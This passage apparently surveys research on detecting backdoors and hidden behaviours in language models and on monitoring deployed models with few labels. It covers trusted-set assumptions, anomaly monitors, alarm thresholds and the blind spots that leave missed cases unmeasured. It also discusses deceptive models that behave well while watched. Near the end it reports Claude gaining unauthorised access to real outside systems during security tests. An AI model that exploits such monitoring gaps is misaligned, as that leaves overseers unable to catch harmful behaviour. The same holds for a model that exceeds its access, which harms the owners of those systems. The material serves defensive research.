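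Keenan and colleagues' argument about flat directions also applies less clearly to natural faults. A backdoor must not interfere with normal behaviour, but a tendency to flatter users could use the same parts of the network as ordinary politeness. Losses on examples of flattery would then correlate with losses on the trusted examples. Christiano proposed testing detectors on natural differences too. For example, a language model may write a character who gets a fact wrong either because the model doesn't know the fact or because it judges that the character wouldn't know it.

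Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They first fine-tune the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model learns the suspect's normal processing but sees no examples of the suspect's hidden behaviour, so the two models' activations should differ most on prompts that trigger that behaviour. The study includes a behaviour that the researchers didn't plant.

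Researchers scored 518 groups of prompts and measured how close the relevant groups came to the top of the list, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For censorship of sensitive political topics in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, comparing activations by distance scored 0.54 and comparing them by angle scored 0.30, while a random order scored 0.16. For a planted behaviour triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, angle did better, scoring 0.78 to distance's 0.48. The censorship result is encouraging evidence that the approach extends beyond planted behaviours, but an operator wouldn't know in advance which comparison to use. Related prompts that don't trigger the behaviour also get high scores, which helps an auditor work out what the trigger is but would cause false alarms on live traffic.

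### What the trusted set has to cover

The model must have produced the trusted answers in the normal way, so checking that they are correct is not enough. Someone who checked only for correctness would accept Bob's correct answers, and a detector fitted to those answers would treat Bob's rule as normal.

ARC describes a simplified rule that shows the trade-off. Suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted set for three reasons: nobody tried to steal it (90% of cases), a guard stopped the thief (9%), or someone tampered with the cameras (1%). The operator doesn't know which reasons are bad, but sets an upper limit on their total share. The detector flags any new case whose reason has a share of the trusted set at or below that limit. With a limit of 2%, it flags tampering and accepts the guard. With a limit of 0.5%, it accepts tampering too, because tampering's 1% share exceeds the limit.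 But the higher limit also flags any harmless reason that accounts for 2% of cases or less.

Experiments show the same problem. When Keenan and colleagues replaced 5% of a trusted set of images with images containing the trigger, the basic version's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and the AUROC of a version that compares images class by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect. A few unnoticed faulty examples in the trusted set therefore don't ruin the detector, but they make it worse at finding that particular fault.

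The failure can be much more severe when the model misbehaves on harmless prompts. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only 200 trusted prompts and adds less than 0.1% to computing time. It measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next and raises an alarm if the pattern is unusual. On two of the four models tested, fewer than 1% of backdoor attacks got past it on average. But one backdoored version of Llama-3-8B also gave backdoor-like replies to ordinary prompts, and 77% of attacks on that version went undetected. A version of Qwen2.5-14B failed in the same way. Min and colleagues exclude both versions from their main averages because these models violate the method's assumption. An operator couldn't exclude such a model without first discovering that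 its trusted behaviour was faulty.

A deceptive model could violate the assumption in a way that is harder to discover. If it behaves well in the trusted set only because this serves a hidden goal, it might later misbehave for the same reason. Christiano hopes a detector could still tell the two cases apart, since the model's decision to answer honestly would have changed. That depends on how finely the detector distinguishes reasons, and a more sensitive detector would also raise more alarms about harmless changes.

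What counts as unusual also depends on the setting. Min and colleagues hid malicious code in a model's input. Their monitor flagged every case in emails, where code is out of place. In programming questions, where code is normal, it flagged only 43% of cases on Llama-3-8B but all of them on Qwen2.5-14B. The code was malicious in both settings, so the difference came from what the model normally processes in each.

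The opposite error is a false alarm about something new but harmless. If the trusted set includes no attempts to steal the diamond, a new defence against a thief could look as suspicious as tampering with the cameras. In the backdoor tests, Min and colleagues' monitor blocked 12% to 16% of harmless prompts on average, even though it was calibrated on similar ones. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) warns that operators who face many false alarms may loosen the threshold, which also lets more unsafe inputs through.

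## Setting alarm thresholds and estimating error rates with few or no labels

Probes, novelty scores and anomaly detectors need an alarm threshold, which researchers usually set, or at least test, with labelled data. An operator without labels can still learn a lot about false alarms, but very little about missed cases.

### A million conversations a day

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are bad, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The best probe for high-stakes conversations had a much lower recall at the same false positive rate.

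| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

Only 80 of the 10,079 alarms are right, or about one in 126. The operator sees only the bottom row of the table. The share of conversations that raise an alarm is

a = πr + (1 − π)f,

where π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Here that is 0.0001 × 0.8 + 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.010079. One equation can't determine three unknowns, but when bad cases are rare, nearly all the alarms come from the second term. If the operator knows only that at most 100 conversations are bad, the false positive rate must lie between 0.998% and 1.008%.

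Recall could still be anything from 0% to 100%. If the detector stopped catching bad conversations altogether, alarms would fall by 80. The number of false alarms varies by about 100 from day to day by chance alone, so nobody would notice the drop.

An operator can therefore set a threshold for a chosen false positive rate without labels. For a rate of about 1%, the threshold is the score that 1% of recent traffic exceeds. This works only if bad cases are rare. If 5% of the traffic were attacks, they might account for all the scores above the threshold, and the false positive rate would be close to zero. The traffic also has to come from the service being monitored, as the many false alarms from Alpman and Altun's transferred probes showed.

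The acceptable false positive rate depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed cases, as did the weights used to set the Gemini probes' threshold. A team that receives a million conversations a day and can review 500 needs a threshold that only 0.05% of them exceed. The team can find that threshold in an afternoon, but without labelled bad cases it won't know how much recall it has given up.

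### How large an audit would have to be

Measuring recall from a hand-checked random sample requires a very large sample when bad conversations are rare. In this example, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain one bad conversation on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would contain none. If it contains exactly one, the estimated recall is either 0% or 100%. Measuring a recall of 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 bad conversations, and therefore a random sample of about 600,000.

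Auditing only the conversations that raised no alarm doesn't help much, because the 20 missed cases are spread over 989,921 conversations. A random sample of 10,000 has an 18% chance of including any of them. If the auditors find none, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate of missed cases is 3 in 10,000, or about 297 missed conversations. With 80 caught, recall could be as low as 21%.

A language model could check far more conversations than people can, but when violations are rare, many of the ones it flags will be false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of content breaks the rules and a labelling model has a false positive rate of 0.1%, roughly half of the violations it measures are false. In the chatbot example, where prevalence is ten times lower, such a model would label about 1,000 good conversations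 a day as bad and correctly identify at most 100 bad ones.

The standard remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which solves the equation above for prevalence:

π = (a − f) / (r − f).

With the detector's true error rates, this gives (0.010079 − 0.01) / (0.8 − 0.01) = 0.0001, which is correct. But if the operator believes the false positive rate is 0.99% instead of 1%, the estimate is 227 bad conversations a day instead of 100, and at 1.01% it is negative. Measuring the false positive rate to within about 0.01 percentage points would take roughly a million labelled good conversations. Estimating this rate from the alarm count doesn't help either, because that requires a limit on the prevalence, which is what the operator is trying to find out.

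Auditors can use their time better by sampling high-scoring conversations more often and weighting the results to compensate. But a bad conversation with a low score and a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection then counts as 10,000 bad conversations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* therefore includes a check for estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted cases.

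### Reviewing only the alarms

Most teams will look mainly at the alarms, because bad cases are easiest to find there. If reviewers check all 10,079 alarms, they learn how many are correct, what kinds of harmless conversation set off the detector, and that there were at least 80 bad conversations. They don't learn how many bad conversations the detector missed, because they would also find 80 if there had been 1,000 and the detector had caught 8% of them. If they find only 40 next month, there may have been fewer attacks, or the attackers may have learned to avoid detection.

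*SCARCE* (2026) estimates the total number of failures from the alarms with the formula

prevalence = share flagged × precision / recall,

where precision is the share of alarms that are right. It measures precision and recall once, on labelled data, and assumes that both stay the same. This is reasonable if good cases almost never score near the threshold, as the paper requires, but not in the chatbot example. If the number of bad conversations doubles to 200, there are 10,158 alarms, and the formula with the old precision gives 101. The precision has in fact nearly doubled, because it depends on how common bad cases are. Reviewing a fresh sample of alarms would correct the precision but not the recall.

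The cases that a detector misses may also differ from those it catches. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audits a language model that labels job postings as remote or not. About 95% of its "remote" labels were right according to the text of the postings, so a reviewer who checked only those would have found few errors. But pay differed by about 6% between the remote jobs it missed and those it caught. For a misuse detector, the missed conversations probably include the best-disguised attacks, so reviewers who study only the alarms may get a misleading picture of what attackers do.

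A company can also write its own bad conversations, send them through the system and count how many raise an alarm. This takes few labels and measures recall directly, but only for the kinds of attack the company thought of. A test with only short prompts, for example, would miss the simpler Gemini probes' weakness on long ones.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some monitors estimate whether a model has become less accurate on a whole batch of inputs, rather than looking for individual bad cases. They suit fairly common errors, such as when the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 15%. In the chatbot example, bad conversations are so rare that doubling them would change the batch average by only 0.01 percentage points.

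The simplest estimate of accuracy without labels is the model's average confidence. If the model is calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence are right, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. Since many models are overconfident, Garg and colleagues use a threshold instead. They choose it on old labelled data so that the share of answers above it matches the model's accuracy. For example, if the model was right on 90% of the old cases, they set the threshold at the confidence that 90% of its answers exceeded, say 0.7. If only 82% of answers exceed 0.7 on new traffic, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

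These estimates need no new labels, but they assume that a given confidence level still corresponds to the same accuracy as before. If the right answers change but the inputs don't, the estimate stays at 90%, as the two-worlds argument implies. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* that confidence-based estimates may work well in some settings, but offer no guarantees because they rely on correlations that don't hold everywhere.

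### Disagreement among plausible models

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* proposes a method called D3M, which looks at how well the training data determine the model's answers. Many slightly different models could fit the same training data. If these alternatives agree with the deployed model on familiar inputs but not on new ones, the deployed model may be wrong more often on the new ones. The procedure is:

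1. Train the classifier with a special last layer, which produces a range of plausible logits for each input instead of a single set.
2. Take a batch of familiar inputs that the model did not train on. Draw 5,000 sets of plausible answers to it, and calculate how often each set differs from the model's own answers. Record the highest rate.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 familiar batches to find out how high the maximum normally gets.
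4. Calculate the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it is in, say, the top 10% of the recorded values.

In symbols, the recorded value for a batch of m inputs is

φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ],

where ȳᵢ is the model's answer to input i, ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the answer in the k-th set, and the bracket counts 1 when they differ. For a batch of ten patients, three sets of answers might differ from the model's on one, none and two patients, which gives φ = 0.2. If 90% of familiar batches have a value below 0.3 and the new batch has 0.5, there is an alarm. Training requires labels, but setting the threshold and running the monitor don't.

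The software draws each answer at random according to its probability, so a model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 will give a different answer about 30% of the time, even if all the alternatives agree with one another. D3M therefore probably responds partly to a general loss of confidence, as the simpler methods do.

### What D3M guarantees

The guarantees apply to an idealised two-class version that searches every alternative model accurate enough on the old data. They assume that the right answer for any given input hasn't changed. If no alternative disagrees with the deployed model more often on new data than on old, the chance of a false alarm stays close to the chosen level, given enough training data. If the highest disagreement is greater on new data than on old, an alarm is very likely when the batch is large enough.

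In an intermediate case, one alternative disagrees more on the new data, but another already disagreed even more on the old data. The maximum disagreement then doesn't rise, so the detection rate is about as low as the false-alarm rate, and larger batches don't help. A more accurate model makes this case less likely because fewer alternatives fit the old data equally well.

Disagreement can also rise without a drop in accuracy. If accuracy drops, at least one alternative, the true rule, must disagree with the model more than before (assuming the search includes it). The paper gives a condition under which more disagreement would imply a drop in accuracy, but no imperfect model can meet it. Disagreement would have to rise by at least twice the size of the shift, plus twice the model's old error rate. But it can't rise by more than the size of the shift, which is the largest change in the probability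 of any set of inputs, because the inputs on which two models disagree are one such set. The guarantee against false alarms therefore covers shifts that leave disagreement unchanged, which is a narrower group than shifts that leave accuracy unchanged.

### D3M on hospital data

In a test on records of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, D3M monitored a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. The model was trained on records from before 2018 and run on each later half-year up to 2021. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with other methods. This is useful because hospital data change all the time, and staff soon ignore a monitor that reacts to every change.

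In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85. Performance fell clearly, and every method they tried detected the drop, with D3M doing about as well as the best of the others. Mortality was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one, and a simple check of the patients' average age would have raised the same alarm. The test shows that D3M can detect a large shift, but not that it detects subtle shifts better than simpler monitors do.

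D3M can work with small batches, but its detection rate varies by dataset. On images of lymph nodes from a new hospital, it detected the harmful shift 89% of the time with 10 images and 99% with 50. On a set of heart-disease records, the rate was only 69% with 50 patients, with large differences between runs, and 99% with 200. These rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose settings that gave high detection rates on data they knew to be harmful, and counted only runs with a false positive rate below 10% on familiar data. An operator can check the false positive rate on familiar data but usually has no known harmful shift to use when choosing settings.

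### Watching continuously without labels

A batch test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is fine for a single check, but an operator who runs it daily on independent batches has a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days. Amoukou and colleagues avoid this with confidence sequences, which are error margins wide enough to hold at all times simultaneously. The operator can then check after each new case, and the limit on the chance of a false alarm covers all the checks together.

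Their method extends earlier work by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which needed the right answer for every case in production. It replaces those answers with a second model, the error estimator, which predicts from an input how wrong the main model will be:

1. Train the error estimator on labelled cases.
2. On further labelled cases, choose a cut-off for what counts as a large error and a second cut-off for the estimator's score. The aim is to flag as many large errors as possible while keeping wrong flags below 20% of all flags.
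3. In production, track the share of cases that the estimator flags. Subtract the share that it flagged wrongly on the labelled data, then subtract an error margin.
4. Raise an alarm when the result exceeds the original share of large errors plus its own margin and a tolerance.

Suppose 10% of the labelled cases had large errors, and the estimator flagged 9% of all cases, 8% correctly and 1% wrongly. In production it flags 18%. Subtracting the 1% of wrong flags, at least 17% of cases should have large errors, or 14% after a margin of 3 points. That exceeds the original 10% plus a margin of 1 point, which triggers an alarm. A more sensitive version compares the 14% with the 8% that the estimator originally flagged correctly.

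The calculation assumes that wrong flags don't become more common in production. If some harmless change raised them from 1% to 9% of cases, the estimator would flag 17%, causing a false alarm. In experiments by Amoukou and colleagues, the assumption held only about half the time, but the violations were mostly below one percentage point, so they had little effect.

The error estimator can be quite inaccurate, as long as it ranks large errors above small ones. In most tests it explained less than 30% of the variation in the main model's errors. But it needs labelled examples of the situations where the main model does badly. In one experiment, an image classifier made many mistakes on photos of blond men, and the researchers gradually gave it more of them. The labelled data also contained blond men, so the estimator could learn to predict errors on them. The method can detect that a weak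 spot found in the labelled data is becoming more common, but it would probably miss a new one. It would also miss a change in the right answers for the same inputs, because the estimator uses only the inputs.

Across thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of those alarms were false. On US census data, where the shifts came from real differences between states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. An alarm from this monitor therefore deserves attention, but the absence of an alarm is much less informative.

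The method would fail at calibration for the chatbot. It requires fewer than 20% of flags to be wrong, but more than 99% of the example detector's flags are wrong.

### Correcting machine-made labels with a few true ones

A small, steady supply of true labels removes many of these assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many labels from another model, which could be a language model acting as a judge. Their estimate of the error rate is

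R = ηM_new + T − ηM_checked.

M_new is the error rate, according to the judge, on cases nobody has checked. T is the error rate people found in a small random sample, and M_checked is the judge's figure for the same sample. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. When η = 0, the judge has no effect.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 of a chatbot's answers and marks 12% wrong. People check another 50 and find 10 wrong (20%). The judge marks seven of those 10 wrong and none of the other 40, so its figure for the 50 answers is 14%, which is 6 points too low. With η = 1, the formula adds those 6 points to the judge's 12%, giving an estimate of 18%.

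The 50 human labels alone give an estimate of 20%, with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The combined estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points, about what 120 human labels alone would give. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the human-labeled sample measures the judge's bias. This holds only if the sample is random and comes from the same period as the rest of the traffic.

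The monitor computes this estimate at every step and averages it over all steps so far. It raises an alarm when the lower confidence limit of the average exceeds the upper confidence limit of the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including a change in which answers are correct, because people keep supplying current labels.

### Results with a language model as judge

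Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small Alibaba model, while it answered questions on medicine, common sense and other subjects. Each step had one true label and 15 from a stronger model. From step 200 on, they added questions that the small model couldn't answer. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 280, and the monitor raised an alarm at about step 500. With the true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530, so the 15 extra labels per step shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220.

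The gain depends on the judge. With η fixed at 1, an alarm took 528 steps on average with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, hardly better than with no judge, and 461 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Choosing η automatically from the last 60 steps reduced these averages to 509 and 450. The researchers had picked the hard questions because Qwen2.5-VL-7B got them wrong, so judges from the same family may have shared many of its mistakes.

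In a test with images that gradually became noisier, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only true labels raised one at about step 800. A fully label-free method raised no alarm during the test. Zhang and colleagues note that the assumptions behind label-free guarantees are hard to check.

Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 steps, then 30%, and the tolerance is 5 points. Even if every error is known, the average doesn't cross 15% until 334 steps after the increase. Amoukou and colleagues average in the same way, so both methods are better at detecting lasting decline than sudden failure. An operator could restart the monitor regularly, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. The false-alarm limit in the language-model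 test was a generous 25% over the whole run, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm further.

The method needs labels soon after the model produces its outputs. It works for chatbot answers that a person can check the same day, but not for consumer loans, because current labels for them don't exist yet.

### How many labels, and why rare failures need more

People had supplied about 500 true labels by the time the alarm went off in the language-model test. Most companies can afford that many, but the error rate in that test was high and had risen sharply. The simplest margin that Zhang and colleagues describe for n labels is √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. At δ = 5%, a margin of five percentage points requires about 600 labels, and a margin of one point about 15,000.

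For the chatbot, a margin as small as the prevalence, 0.01 percentage points, would take about 150 million labels. Better formulas for rare events need far fewer, but they all still need some bad cases, and finding 30 takes about 300,000 random conversations.

A judge doesn't solve this problem. With 1,000 human labels, a single conversation on which the judge and the human disagree moves the estimate by 0.1 percentage points, which is ten times the true prevalence. If the sample contains no disagreements, the correction is zero and the judge's mistakes on conversations outside the sample stay in the estimate.

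To estimate how often a model itself fails, developers can deliberately make failures more common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples outputs under conditions that amplify a rare failure, labels 1,024 of them, and reweights the results to estimate the failure's normal rate. The estimates stayed close to the true rates down to a few failures per 100,000 outputs. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, labeling 1,024 ordinary outputs would find 0.03 failures on average.

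This is a large saving, but the method works only for failures that the amplified samples include. On more complex programming tasks, where a failure can take many forms, some of the estimates were far too low because the samples contained few of those forms. Others were far too high because one rare failure appeared once and received a very large weight. The method also can't estimate how many users are attempting something harmful, because it measures how a model behaves on a chosen set of tasks.

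### Judging a developer's monitoring from outside

Missed cases are even harder for people outside the company to find. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

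An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models, including tests of that monitoring and its limitations. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the report, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they saw only cases that Anthropic had found and chosen to describe. To estimate recall, they would have needed a random sample of raw transcripts or permission to plant test cases.

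Access to raw transcripts can reveal incidents that a review of alarms would miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests. The scan found three cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, but the automated search that chose what to scan had overlooked some transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among the overlooked ones. The first scan could not have raised an alarm for this incident because it never included those transcripts.

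Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but a search with 47% recall would also find all four about one time in twenty.
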